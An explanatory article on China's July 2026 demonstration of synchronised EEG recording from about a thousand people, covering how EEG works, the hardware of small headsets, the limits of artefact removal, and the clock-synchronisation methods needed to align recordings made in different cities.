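# China's July 2026 recording of EEG from about a thousand people at once

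## The July 2026 demonstration and what EEG is

On the afternoon of 22 July 2026, during a product launch in Beijing, the Chinese company NeuroDance (神舞科技, sometimes called "Shenwu Technology") simultaneously recorded the brain waves of about a thousand people in Beijing and the southern province of Guangdong. The next day, state television described it as the world's first synchronous recording of that size across different places. The company used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity as small voltages between electrodes on the scalp. The announced purpose was to collect such recordings in bulk and train AI models on them.

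The most detailed account of the launch is 中金在线's *千人脑电同步打开神经数据新空间* (2026), a commentary on the finance portal CNFOL. It was written for investors in the sector, but it is more cautious than most of the news coverage. According to the commentary, NeuroDance launched the ND1000, which records muscle, heart and breathing signals along with EEG; two portable EEG systems, the ND8 and ND8 Ultra; and NeuroAI, a data platform for pooling and analysing recordings from many people.

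快科技's *我国脑机接口重磅突破！攻克两大技术难关 全球首次千人跨地域脑电同步采集* (2026), a technology site's retelling of the television report, reports that a thousand or more devices ran in different cities, which works out to one per person. Neither account specifies which model each person wore or what people did during the recording. They may have watched the launch, worked through a task or sat still with their eyes closed, and the recordings would suit quite different purposes in each case.

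### What EEG measures

The voltages that EEG measures on the scalp come mainly from signals passing between nerve cells. When one cell in the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) signals to another, charged atoms flow across the receiving cell's membrane for some tens of milliseconds, making one end of the cell slightly more negative than the other. A single cell's field is too weak to measure at the scalp. But pyramidal cells, the most common kind in the cortex, lie side by side and point the same way, roughly at right angles to the surface. When many thousands of them receive input at about the same moment, their fields add up instead of cancelling, and EEG records the sum. The sharp spikes that cells send down their fibres contribute little, because they last only about a millisecond and rarely coincide.

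The voltage at the skin is roughly 10 to 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt), and an AA battery supplies at least 15,000 times as much. A blink or a clenched jaw easily swamps the brain's signal, and researchers call this kind of interference an artefact. Voltage is a difference between two points, so each EEG channel records the voltage at one electrode minus the voltage at a shared reference electrode, often on or behind an ear. A badly attached reference therefore spoils every channel.

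On a screen, the channels look like wavy lines, which is why people call them "brain waves". Some are regular enough to see by eye. When people close their eyes and relax, the alpha rhythm, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, grows stronger over the back of the head. In deep sleep, slower waves of fewer than 4 cycles per second are most prominent. Most uses of EEG start by measuring how strong a rhythm is, when it shifts, or how the voltage changes in the half-second after a sound or a flash.

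The great strength of the method is timing. The fields spread through the head almost instantly, so EEG follows the brain's activity millisecond by millisecond, whereas functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, lags by seconds. Its weakness is location. The skull conducts electricity poorly and smears the fields on their way out, so that each electrode picks up a blend from a wide stretch of cortex. In the standard notation

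x(t) = A s(t) + n(t)

where x(t) is the list of channel voltages at time t, s(t) is the activity of each small patch of cortex, A is a table of how strongly each patch shows up at each electrode, and n(t) is noise. A headset has somewhere between a handful and a few hundred channels, and the cortex has many thousands of patches. Infinitely many patterns of activity would therefore produce exactly the same readings. Software can choose among them only by adding assumptions, for instance that the active area is small or that neighbouring patches behave alike.

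EEG's fine timing is the reason to align NeuroDance's thousand headsets to the millisecond. One cycle of a 10-per-second alpha rhythm lasts 100 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond error would make two people's waves look exactly out of step when they were in step. The blurring limits how much detail the data can yield, however many people contribute.

### Brain-computer interfaces, with and without surgery

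Chinese coverage categorized the event under brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which measure brain activity and turn it into commands or information for a machine. *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines BCIs as systems that bypass speech, touch and the other senses. In *记者实测脑机接口，看“科幻”如何落地到临床*, 罗 (2026), a reporter for the Beijing News, described trying one at a laboratory in Tianjin. Staff fitted an electrode cap, dripped saline onto the scalp to improve conduction, and stuck two pads over the muscles of one arm. The reporter imagined making a fist. After a while the pads began to stimulate the muscles and the fingers curled, though the reporter had not tried to move them.

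That cap is non-invasive because it sits on the skin. 新华网's *脑机接口，前景有多广？* (2026), an explainer from the state news agency, sorts BCIs by where the electrodes go. Non-invasive systems keep them outside the scalp, semi-invasive ones place them under the skull on the surface of the brain or its membranes, and invasive ones insert them into the brain tissue. Ni Guangjian, a professor at Tianjin University, told 罗 that implants locate activity more precisely and give a cleaner signal, while scalp recording needs no surgery, is safer and covers the whole brain.

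Medical uses of BCIs are more advanced. In March 2026 the Shanghai company 博睿康 (Neuracle) obtained a certificate for a BCI as a Class III medical device, China's highest risk category. *脑机接口正在加速闯关* (2026), an article in the state newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily), describes it as the first such certificate anywhere for an invasive BCI. Less than four months later, Huashan Hospital in Shanghai prescribed the device to a patient whose spinal cord had been damaged in a car crash ten years before. The patient regained some control of a hand. The device's electrodes lie outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so it counts as semi-invasive under Xinhua's scheme, but the Chinese press uses these terms loosely.

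A recording like July's had to use scalp electrodes, because nobody would implant electrodes in a thousand healthy volunteers for a product launch. The demonstration covered only the first half of a BCI. The accounts describe collecting and aligning signals, but not anyone using them to control a machine.

### One television report, many versions

Most of the news stories are based on a single text from CCTV Finance, the business arm of the state broadcaster. 第一财经's *中国脑机接口重要突破 首次实现跨地域上千人同步脑电信号采集* (2026), on the business site Yicai, and 财联社's *中国脑机接口重要突破 首次实现跨地域上千人同步脑电信号采集* (2026), from the newswire Cailian Press, carry it almost word for word and credit the broadcaster. 香港中通社's *中國腦機接口突破* (2026), from a Hong Kong news agency, does the same and specifies the date as the afternoon of 22 July. Because these stories share a source, they are no stronger evidence than a single report.

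The number of participants changed in translation. The Chinese phrase 上千人 means a thousand people or somewhat more, because 上 indicates that a count reaches the figure after it. "Thousands" would be 数千. The same text also describes collection "on the thousand-person scale" (千人级). But Dexter (2026), in *Китай сообщил о прорыве в технологиях интерфейсов «мозг — компьютер»* for the Russian technology site iXBT, wrote of thousands of people and thousands of hours of recordings. Zhitong Finance's English stock-market note, *Large-scale EEG Acquisition Technology Welcomed Major Breakthrough*, also gives "thousands of people". About a thousand is the better figure. None of these versions gives an exact headcount or the number of people whose recordings were usable.

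Accounts also differ on where the recording took place. The investment commentary on 中金在线 gives Beijing and Guangdong, while another account names five cities. Both can be right only if every city outside Beijing is in Guangdong. Until someone publishes a list of sites with the number of people at each, "Beijing and at least one other place far to the south" is about as much as the evidence supports. How people were divided among the sites matters for a claim about synchronising across distance, because recording 990 people in one hall and ten in another would be a different feat from recording five groups of 200.

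CCTV's text credits "China's research team" with a new EEG device and mentions neither NeuroDance nor a product launch. The date, headcount and technical claims match the launch described in the commentary on 中金在线, so they are almost certainly the same event. But a viewer could easily have mistaken a company's product launch for the announcement of an academic result.

### Where NeuroDance came from

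The academic wording has some basis. 中山网's *脑控无人机亮相！翠亨这场对接会推动脑机技术产业化落地* (2026), a local news report from the Guangdong city of Zhongshan, traces the company's core team to Tsinghua University's Neural Engineering Laboratory, which dates from 2004. The laboratory had already recorded EEG from a theater audience. Tsinghua University's *Neuroaesthetics Enters the Theater* (2025) describes how the group fitted volunteers with portable EEG devices it had made, calibrated each person's signal 40 to 50 minutes before the curtain rose, and recorded them as they watched a live dance drama. Li Zexuan, a doctoral researcher there, said that brain synchronisation rose at the most dramatic moments, but the university's news item gives neither the number of volunteers nor any statistics. The July demonstration looks like a much larger version of the same idea, recording many people together in ordinary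 surroundings.

NeuroDance has its research and production centre in Zhongshan, which may be why Guangdong was the second location. Its first product was an EEG headset for flying drones. 曾 (2025), in *Mind-controlled Drones Comes into Reality*, reported that the company launched the ND8 on 12 April 2025, that it was already in mass production, and that its base model cost about a tenth as much as comparable foreign equipment. Users could fly a drone with it after 10 to 20 minutes of preparation. That same month, the organisers of a robotics contest built an event around it. World Robot Conference's *脑控飞行控制赛项参赛说明* (2025) required teams to write their own software using the ND8's data feed and steer a small drone past at least three waypoints with brain signals.

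So the ND8 had already been on sale for more than a year when NeuroDance, according to the commentary on 中金在线, "released" it in Beijing. What was new in July was the Ultra version, the ND1000, the data platform or a revision of the older headset. CCTV's phrase "new EEG acquisition device", in the singular, does not identify which one.

### The claims

In its text, CCTV calls the recording a world first but cites no survey of earlier recordings. Whether it was the first depends a good deal on what counts as the same kind of recording.

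The developers also told CCTV that they had solved two problems: keeping the signal accurate in a small device, and overcoming network delays so that devices in different places are synchronized to the millisecond. 快科技 attributes the synchronization to a dedicated timing-calibration algorithm. However, "millisecond-level" (毫秒级) is imprecise. It could mean an error of one millisecond or, read loosely, tens of milliseconds, and the reports give neither an average nor a maximum error.

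A third claim is that a single session yields more than a thousand hours of EEG. A thousand people who each wear a headset for an hour would produce a thousand hours in total. 快科技 presents this as something the system can do, while the commentary on 中金在线 more cautiously describes it as what the developers expect. Neither source reports how much EEG NeuroDance recorded on 22 July. If the session lasted only a few minutes of the launch, the total would be under a hundred hours.

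The largest claim is about AI. Developers now train models on text, pictures and video, which CCTV's text calls indirect information. It says that with enough EEG, AI could understand people's cognitive states directly from neural signals. 快科技 goes further and predicts that AI will precisely identify attention, fatigue and emotion, followed by driver warnings, early screening for neurological disease and brain-controlled aids for disabled people. All of this is still in the future. The commercial source is the most cautious about these claims. It describes the event as a test of data-collection capacity, warns that no neural model has resulted and that BCIs cannot accurately read specific thoughts, and asks the company to publish fuller measures of signal quality.

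That request seems right, but press coverage from July to November 2026 mentions no paper, dataset or technical report on the demonstration. The press may have missed a scientific publication. For now, the claims are based on the public demonstration and what the developers told journalists.

### The boom around it

When NeuroDance made its announcement, China's BCI industry was well funded and had government support. According to a commentary on 中金在线, the industry ministry set up a committee on BCI standards in June 2025, and in July 2025 seven government departments set the goal of a first working system of technology, industry and standards by 2027, including lighter and faster non-implanted devices. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 then named BCIs as a future source of growth, and the 2026 government work report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, mentioned them for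 the first time, as 经济日报 reported. 陈 and 刘 (2026), in *蒸馏”你的大脑，脑机这门生意竟然价值上亿*, counted 47 investment deals worth over 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in the whole of 2025 and close to 60 per cent of all the money the Chinese sector has ever raised. Roughly 2 billion of that went to 强脑科技 (BrainCo) in a single round. 经济日报 gives Shanghai's total as 2.117 billion yuan, or 38.94 per cent of the national total, which implies about 5.4 billion for the country. But the city's share of deals implies only 27 nationwide, so the two counts evidently define the field differently. Other Chinese reports put the half-year total above 7.2 billion yuan, a figure that an English version misprints as ten times higher.

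The sales pitch for BCIs has changed along with the funding. 陈 and 刘 wrote that early BCI companies talked almost entirely about medicine, but that by 2026 more and more of them were presenting the technology as a way for AI to read human intentions. The July demonstration, presented as a source of training data for AI, closely fits the newer pitch. Within a day, Zhitong Finance had paired the CCTV report with a list of related Hong Kong shares.

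In October 2026 the company showed its products to hospitals, care homes and schools in Zhongshan. 中山网 reported that a member of staff flew a drone by EEG there, and that an ND1000 with a Class II medical certificate was on display as a sleep-diagnosis machine. Li Yang, a deputy general manager, said that the machine only collects data and that treatment is up to doctors. Li also said the company would keep building EEG datasets from its Zhongshan trials and gradually expand into emotion recognition and health management. On 21 November a national BCI conference included the ND series in a list of fifteen landmark achievements, alongside brain implants and an EEG chip. *2026脑机接口十五项标志性成果发布* (2026), a brief notice on the finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives no selection criteria and does not mention the thousand-person recording.

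## How a small headset records brain signals

According to the state television text on 第一财经, NeuroDance's developers had to keep the signal accurate while making the device smaller. The electronics are probably the easier part, since a laboratory-grade wireless amplifier can already weigh as little as 84 grams. A small headset loses most of its accuracy because it has fewer electrodes and they make poorer contact with the skin.

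### At the skin

An EEG electrode has to convert the current carried by charged atoms in the body into a current carried by electrons in a wire. The main obstacle is the outermost layer of skin, which is dry and conducts badly. Laboratories usually rub the skin lightly and fill the gap between it and the electrode with conductive gel. This lowers the contact's impedance (its opposition to a changing current) to roughly 5 to 10 kilohms. Dry electrodes, often metal or rubber pins that reach between the hairs, avoid the mess of gel, but their impedance can reach hundreds of kilohms. Semi-dry electrodes use sponges soaked in salt water and fall in between.

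Meng, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SignBrain*, describe a semi-dry wireless headset they developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has sixteen channels on two claw-shaped halves, whose fingers slide under the hair instead of pressing it flat. Each finger ends in a swivelling cup that keeps its sponge flat against the scalp. A trained person can fit the headset in under three minutes. In ten hospital participants with different amounts of hair, average impedance stayed below 18 kilohms. The signal's baseline can drift during long sessions, so each cup has an opening for topping up the salt water.

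High impedance costs surprisingly little of the signal itself. With an 18-kilohm contact and an amplifier whose input impedance is 1 gigohm, the loss is about 0.002 per cent. But any resistance also produces a small random voltage from heat, of size

V = √(4kTRB)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and B the width of the frequency band. Over a 40-hertz band, 18 kilohms gives about 0.1 microvolts of noise and 500 kilohms about 0.6. Real contacts are noisier than this minimum.

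Movement distorts the signal more. Metal touching salty liquid acts like a weak battery, producing a steady voltage that can reach a few hundred millivolts. If that voltage is 100 millivolts and a jolt changes it by 1 per cent, the recording shifts by 1 millivolt, ten times the size of a large brain wave. Gel partly cushions the contact, but a dry pin can slide.

Dry electrodes are quicker to set up than gel ones. *Enobio 8*, Neuroelectrics' product page for an eight-channel wireless system, gives a set-up time of 1 to 2 minutes with dry electrodes and 8 to 12 with gel. For a thousand people, that is around 25 hours of work with dry electrodes and 170 with gel, unless the wearers fit the headsets themselves. NeuroDance must have faced the same time constraint in July, but the coverage does not describe the electrodes or the fitting.

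### Reference and amplifier

Each channel measures the voltage difference between one electrode and a shared reference electrode, so the reference's position affects every channel. SignBrain's reference sits at the crown of the head. The nearest electrodes on either side pick up much of the same brain activity as the reference, and the subtraction removes this shared activity. Analysts can later recompute each channel against the average of all the electrodes, but this average is a good neutral reference only when many electrodes cover the head evenly.

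The subtraction also removes interference. Mains wiring induces a 50-hertz voltage over the whole body, and because it reaches both electrodes almost equally, a good amplifier cancels nearly all of it. Engineers measure this ability as the common-mode rejection ratio, in decibels (dB):

CMRR = 20 log₁₀(gain for differences ÷ gain for shared voltage)

*Wireless EEG Acquisition System*, an equipment listing at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, says a wireless amplifier made by Neuracle reduces shared interference by 120 dB. That is a factor of a million, so 1 volt of interference shrinks to 1 microvolt. SignBrain's 111 dB would leave about 2.8 microvolts.

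Those figures assume that the two contacts are equally good. If their impedances differ by 10 kilohms and the amplifier's input impedance is 1 gigohm, one part in 100,000 of the shared voltage becomes a difference between them. For 1 volt of interference, that is 10 microvolts, ten times what the amplifier itself lets through. A mismatch of 100 kilohms, which is easy to get with dry electrodes, makes it 100 microvolts. One volt is a severe case, and headsets use an extra electrode to feed an inverted copy of the shared voltage back into the body, which cancels much of the hum before it reaches the amplifier. A filter can then remove most of the rest. Still, a decibel figure measured on a bench is a poor guide to how well a headset rejects interference when it sits badly on someone's hair.

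### From voltage to file

An analogue-to-digital converter turns the amplified voltage into numbers. The Neuracle unit has a 24-bit converter and a span of 750 millivolts, from −375 to +375. Its steps are therefore

750,000 µV ÷ 2²⁴ = 750,000 µV ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.045 µV

The unit's own noise is up to 0.4 microvolts (root mean square, a kind of average), or about nine of the converter's steps. The last three of the 24 bits therefore record mostly noise, and a finer converter would not improve the recording. The wide voltage range is more useful, because electrode offsets and jolts fit within it.

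The university also owns a smaller system. XJTLU's *Emotiv Epoc X* lists fourteen channels with salt-soaked felt pads. In 14-bit mode, the headset measures voltage in steps of 0.51 microvolts, over a span of only 8.4 millivolts. An electrode's steady offset could easily exceed that span, so the headset blocks slow voltages. It keeps only frequencies between 0.16 and 43 hertz, which include most of the familiar brain rhythms. Much of the electrical activity of muscles lies above that band, so the recording lacks some of the evidence an analyst would use to recognise a clenched jaw.

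Meng and colleagues list SignBrain as a 24-bit device with a range of ±17,578 microvolts and steps of 0.53 microvolts. Dividing the full range by the step size gives about 66,000 levels, which corresponds to about 16 bits rather than the listed 24. The headset compresses its data before sending them, which may account for the difference. Steps of half a microvolt are still fine enough for most EEG.

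The converter must also take more than two readings during each cycle of the fastest wave it is meant to capture. Otherwise, fast activity appears in the recording as slower waves that were not in the original signal. Epoc X provides 128 or 256 readings a second from each channel, while SignBrain provides up to 976 over Bluetooth and up to 2,000 over a cable.

| | Neuracle wireless amplifier | SignBrain | Epoc X |
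|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 8 to 64 | 16 | 14 |
| Readings per second | up to 16,000 | 976 by Bluetooth, 2,000 by cable | 128 or 256 |
| Step size | 0.045 µV | 0.53 µV | 0.51 or 0.13 µV |
| Wireless link | Wi-Fi | Bluetooth | Bluetooth or USB receiver |
| Battery life | up to 6 hours | over 8 hours | 6 to 12 hours |
| Weight | 84 g | 160 g | 170 g |

A headset that records 16 channels at 976 readings a second, with 24 bits per reading, produces about 375,000 bits a second. One that records 64 channels at 1,000 readings a second produces about 1.5 million, which is more than low-energy Bluetooth can comfortably carry. Each headset can send less in a hall with hundreds of them, because they share the radio band with one another and with everyone's phones. If a headset doesn't store its own copy of the data, any data lost in transmission leave a gap in the recording, and a half-second gap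 removes about five cycles of the alpha rhythm.

Wireless transmission also drains the battery. The Epoc X runs for up to twelve hours with its own USB receiver, but only six over Bluetooth. Either is long enough for a product launch, but a device that has to record a whole night's sleep has a much smaller margin.

### Averaging

Researchers can recover a response much smaller than the noise by repeating the same event many times. Suppose that each recording contains the same response s plus random noise of typical size σ. Averaging N recordings leaves s unchanged. If the noise in one recording is independent of the noise in the others, the variances add, so the sum of the noises has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

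variance of the average = Nσ² ÷ N² = σ² ÷ N

Averaging N trials reduces the typical size of the noise from σ to σ/√N. With 20 microvolts of noise, most of it unrelated brain activity, a 5-microvolt response is invisible in a single trial. Averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 2 microvolts, and the response becomes visible. Halving the noise to 1 microvolt takes 400 trials.

Averaging over a thousand people would in principle cut the noise about 32-fold, which is one attraction of a mass recording. But the people must all respond to the same event in roughly the same way, and their recordings must line up in time. Their noise must also be independent, and in an audience it often is not. People blink at the same cut in a film and laugh at the same joke. If the noise in any two recordings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

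σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

and however many people take part, it never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand people reduce 20 microvolts of noise to about 2.1 microvolts instead of 0.6. Nor does averaging over a crowd make any one person's recording clearer, and a device meant to warn a tired driver has only that one recording to work with.

### What NeuroDance has disclosed

Press accounts of the ND8, ND8 Ultra and ND1000 give almost none of the figures in the table above, omitting channel count, sampling rate, noise level and battery life. The 8 in "ND8" may stand for eight channels, but the names are a poor guide because the ND1000 certainly does not have a thousand. Teams in the 2025 drone contest must have had some of these figures, because they had to write software for the ND8's data feed.

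Zeng reported a price one tenth that of the foreign equivalent, but the coverage includes neither an amount in yuan nor the name of a rival product. Foreign products range from consumer headsets to research systems that cost many times more, so the comparison is hard to use. There is also no explanation in the coverage of what "Ultra" adds in the name ND8 Ultra.

The commentary on 中金在线 presents the ND1000 as the high-precision model in the range and the ND8 models as portable devices for everyday settings. Li Yang, the deputy general manager, told 中山网 that the company's team could record fourteen types of signal from the body at the same time. Another description gives the number of indicators as more than 24. Both figures can be right, since one signal can yield several indicators. A breathing trace, for example, gives both the breathing rate and the number of pauses. Without a list of the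 signals and indicators, readers can't tell much about the quality of the EEG from either figure.

The ND1000's reported Class II medical certificate concerns sleep. Patients wear the device overnight while it records brain activity and interruptions in breathing, and it then generates a report for a doctor. 中山网 gives no certificate number. Class II is the middle of China's three risk categories for medical devices. These categories are separate from the four levels of sleep monitor described in *《多导睡眠监测设备》编制说明* (2026), the drafting notes for a planned Chinese standard. Level I equipment records at least eight measurements with staff present all night, and level II records at least seven without them. Levels III and IV record fewer and are suitable only for screening. The coverage does not say which level the ND1000 meets.

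According to the same notes, existing standards lack systematic rules for these monitors' signal accuracy and resistance to interference, so hospitals have trouble comparing results from different machines. The ND1000's certificate is therefore weak evidence about how its EEG compares with a laboratory system's, and no evidence about how well an ND8 records from someone sitting in a crowded hall.

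### A headset beside a laboratory amplifier

To compare the small SignBrain device with a laboratory system, Meng and colleagues recorded the same participants on the same day with SignBrain and with the BrainAmp DC, a 32-channel German desktop amplifier. The participants rested with their eyes closed. The researchers kept the frequencies from 0.5 to 40 hertz and compared how much signal each device picked up at each frequency. They judged SignBrain's background noise to be as low as the BrainAmp's and lower than an Emotiv headset's.

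This evidence is encouraging but limited, partly because the researchers were testing their own product. The paper doesn't report the number of participants in the comparison, a statistic for how closely the recordings agreed, or the share of data discarded. Two devices with similar noise at rest can also differ greatly once people move.

They also tried a harder task, in which participants closed their eyes and imagined writing each letter of the alphabet for three seconds. A neural network trained to identify the letters reached 86.5 per cent accuracy with 800 sets of SignBrain data and 81.1 per cent with 900 sets from the desktop amplifier. The headset is still unlikely to be the better instrument. Its score comes from ten attempts at each of the 26 letters, of which the network identified 225 out of 260 correctly. The paper gives no such count for the desktop amplifier, so it is hard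 to tell whether the five-point gap is more than chance.

A bigger problem with the design is that participants imagined the letters in alphabetical order, so anything that changed slowly during a run, such as a drying sponge or growing tiredness, changed along with the letters. The network could have learned partly from that drift. Shuffling the letters would have ruled this out.

Another test gives stronger evidence that the hardware works. Letters flickered on a screen at different rates between 8 and 26.9 hertz, and activity in the visual cortex tends to match the rate of such flicker. SignBrain picked up six of these rhythms at the back of one participant's head, each within about 0.06 hertz of the flicker rate. The headset clearly records brain activity. But the response to flicker is one of the strongest and most regular in EEG, so a headset that detects it may still miss much fainter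 signals.

### Removing artefacts

The simplest way to deal with an artefact is to throw away the seconds that contain it. Software can, for example, reject any stretch in which the voltage passes 100 microvolts. This works well for blinks and jolts, but it may leave little data from a restless person. Filtering keeps the whole recording and removes only certain frequencies. It works much better on mains hum, which stays close to 50 hertz, than on muscle activity, which overlaps in frequency with the faster brain rhythms.

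Independent component analysis is a common way to remove artifacts such as blinks from longer recordings. Scalp voltages are mixtures of signals from many sources, and the method computes weighted combinations of the channels that vary as independently of one another as possible. A blink usually ends up in a single component, strongest at the forehead. The analyst sets that component to zero and converts the rest back into channels, which removes the blink without discarding the seconds around it.

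The method can find at most as many components as there are channels. With 64 channels, an analyst can remove five artefacts and still have 59 components. With eight channels, blinks, sideways glances, the heartbeat and the muscles on each side of the jaw could take up five components, leaving three for brain activity. In practice the separation is worse than this, and brain activity and artefacts end up in the same component, so an analyst can't remove the artefact without losing some of the brain signal.

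Having few channels also makes it harder to make up for a bad electrode. Software can estimate a missing channel from close neighbours on a dense cap, but on a small headset the neighbours may be many centimetres away. If the only electrode at the back of the head fails, the headset loses its best signal of the alpha rhythm. Epoc X and the Neuracle unit both have motion sensors, which help a little by flagging when the head moved, but can't be used to work out what the EEG would have looked like if the head had stayed still.

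Artefacts can also make a system seem to measure brain activity better than it does. Epoc X's listed features include detecting blinks, smiles and clenched teeth with the same headset that records the EEG. A system meant to measure concentration might be responding partly to frowning, and it could still perform well as long as people frowned when they concentrated.

### How much of the July recording was usable

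Headsets that switch on and send data do not always produce usable recordings, and the losses from different causes multiply. Suppose that a thousand people wear headsets for an hour, 95 per cent of the headsets work throughout, 98 per cent of the data arrive, 85 per cent of the channels have good contact and 70 per cent of the time is free of serious artefacts. That would leave the equivalent of about 550 clean hours. These percentages are invented, but NeuroDance could replace them with real ones from its own files.

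Lost data matters more when researchers compare people at the same moment. If each person's signal is clean 70 per cent of the time and the bad moments fall at random, two people's signals are both clean 49 per cent of the time, and ten people's are all clean less than 3 per cent of the time. Researchers can keep more of the data by comparing people in pairs, but each pair's result then comes from a different set of moments.

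The most useful disclosure would be how many people's recordings passed a quality check, and the rule for passing. Contact impedance at the beginning and end of the session would show whether the electrodes kept good contact with the scalp, and the longest gap in each recording would show whether the radio link kept working. NeuroDance could also have asked everyone to close their eyes for a minute. This should make the alpha rhythm visibly stronger in most people, so the share of headsets that picked up the change would be a simple test of whether they were recording brain activity. Recording a few dozen of the same people again with a laboratory amplifier would show how much the small device had missed.

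## How recordings from different cities are put on one clock

To compare EEG from Beijing with EEG from Guangdong, an analyst has to know which readings in the two files were taken at the same instant. Each headset times its readings with its own clock, and no two of the thousand clocks agree exactly. NeuroDance's developers told CCTV that they had aligned their devices to the millisecond. Other groups have published methods for doing this and reported the errors that remain.

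### Why the clocks disagree

The clock offset is the difference between the times that two clocks show at the same moment. If it never changed, a single measurement would be enough to correct a whole recording. But each clock counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at quite the same rate. The resulting clock drift is usually given in parts per million (ppm). A clock that runs 20 ppm fast, which is ordinary for a cheap crystal, gains

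20 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 s = 0.072 s = 72 ms

in an hour. A headset meant to take 250 readings a second would take 18 too many in that time. If another headset's clock ran slow by the same amount, the two would end up 144 ms apart.

Published recordings show drift of about this size. *WildPPG* (2024), a dataset of pulse and heart signals from sensors worn on the body, reports that two of its devices could drift up to 2 seconds apart in 14 hours. That is about 40 ppm, the difference between a crystal running 20 ppm fast and one running 20 ppm slow. *HumanCOIN* (2026), a dataset of people doing manual tasks, reports a median EEG drift of 0.35 ms a minute, with individual recordings ranging from 0.03 to 0.92 ms a minute. At the median rate, the error would reach 21 ms after an hour.

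Buffering also adds a delay. Many devices collect readings and send them in batches, and if the receiving computer stamps each batch on arrival, the oldest readings get a time that is too late. Kothe, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *The lab streaming layer for synchronized multimodal recording*, measured such delays with Lab Streaming Layer (LSL), free software for recording from several laboratory devices at once. They fed the same electrical pulse into two instruments. The recorded times differed by 12.20 ms when one computer ran everything and by 6.26 ms when the work was spread over several. The difference varied by only about 0.15 ms from pulse to pulse, so they could subtract it. Wireless links and large buffers can add several tens of milliseconds. The software cannot detect a delay inside the device, so someone has to measure it, and do so again whenever the driver or operating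 system changes.

The network delay that CCTV's text mentions causes trouble mainly because the messages that compare the clocks also have to cross the network. The readings themselves can arrive five seconds late with the right time still attached, if the headset stamps them before sending them.

### Measuring the offset

The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which many computers use to set their clocks over the internet, measures the offset between two clocks by sending a message back and forth between them. *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010) describes the current version. A headset using NTP sends a message to a server and records the sending time, t1, on its own clock. The server records on its clock when the message arrives, t2, and when it replies, t3. The headset then records when the reply arrives, t4.

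Suppose that the server's clock is ahead by θ, the message takes d₁ to get there and the reply takes d₂ to come back. Then

t2 − t1 = θ + d₁

t3 − t4 = θ − d₂

and the average of the two is

((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2 = θ + (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

The protocol uses this average as the offset. The error is half the difference between the two delays, so equal delays cause no error, however long they are.

For example, suppose the server's clock is 100 ms ahead of the headset's, and a message takes 40 ms to reach the server and 20 ms to come back. The headset sends its message at t1 = 0. The server receives it at t2 = 140 on its own clock and replies 5 ms later, at t3 = 145. The reply reaches the headset at t4 = 65 on the headset's clock. The formula gives (140 + 80) ÷ 2 = 110 ms, 10 ms more than the true difference.

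More careful arithmetic can't remove this error, because the four times would be the same if the server were really 110 ms ahead and both delays were 30 ms. The headset can calculate only the total travel time, (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2) = 60 ms, so the error is at most 30 ms either way.

Delays are more unequal on some routes than on others. Novick and Lombardi, in *Practical Limitations of NTP Time Transfer*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that unequal delays typically limit NTP's accuracy to about 1 ms over networks such as the public internet. *G-SINC* (2022), a proposal for synchronising clocks more robustly, puts NTP's accuracy in large deployments on the order of milliseconds, even under ideal conditions. The server can also be wrong. *Challenges in Time Transfer using the Network Time Protocol (NTP)* (2017) reports that several years of monitoring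 from clients in the United States found significant errors in a few top-level time servers, including some run by national agencies.

In a recording like July's, a network link that is slower in one direction than the other could shift the timestamps of every recording at one site by the same amount. The recordings from Guangdong would then align well with one another but poorly with those from Beijing. An accuracy figure based on headsets in the same hall would not include this error.

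### Correcting the drift

One exchange gives a noisy estimate of the offset at one moment, so synchronisation software repeats it. Every five seconds, LSL by default makes about ten exchanges within 200 ms and keeps the one with the shortest round trip, which probably spent the least time waiting in queues. This removes most of the error from temporary congestion, but not the error from a route that is always slower in one direction.

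The software can then fit a straight line through the estimates:

offset(t) = a + bt

Here a is the offset at the start and b is the drift. A clock that gains 72 ms an hour has b = 20 ppm. Subtracting the line from the time stamps corrects both the offset and the drift. *MoBILAB*, a toolbox for analysing EEG from people as they move, does this when it opens an LSL file.

The fitted line is much more accurate than the individual estimates. One estimate every five seconds gives 720 in an hour. If each has an independent random error of 5 ms, the line is accurate to about 5 ÷ √720 ≈ 0.2 ms in the middle of the hour and about 0.4 ms at the ends.

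A single straight line fits a clock's drift only while the drift is steady. A crystal's rate changes with temperature, so a headset that warms up on someone's head may need a curve or several shorter lines. A device that restarts needs a new line. Kothe and colleagues also warn that straight-line smoothing can distort the timing badly when a device changes its sampling rate or loses many packets, as a Bluetooth headset does when it goes in and out of range.

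Repairing the timing afterwards, without regular clock exchanges, is harder. *The Metrology Atlas* (2026) describes an attempt on VitalDB, a collection of recordings from patients in surgery. The monitors had separate clocks that drifted, and that jumped whenever a device corrected its time. The project modelled those clocks and matched events that appeared in two signals, such as a burst of muscle activity. Across 2,737 recordings, this cut the median timing error between EEG and heart recordings from 794 ms to 42 ms, which is still nearly half a cycle of the alpha rhythm.

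### Five ways to share a clock

NTP and LSL both run on ordinary hardware. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses a similar exchange of messages, but network cards and switches stamp each message as it passes, which avoids the delays that software adds. On suitable equipment, PTP can be accurate to less than a microsecond. Kothe and colleagues note that it needs dedicated hardware, which ordinary links between cities rarely have along the whole route. Meinberg, a maker of time servers, explains in its technical note *Time Synchronization Errors Caused by Network Asymmetries* that unequal delays also affect PTP.

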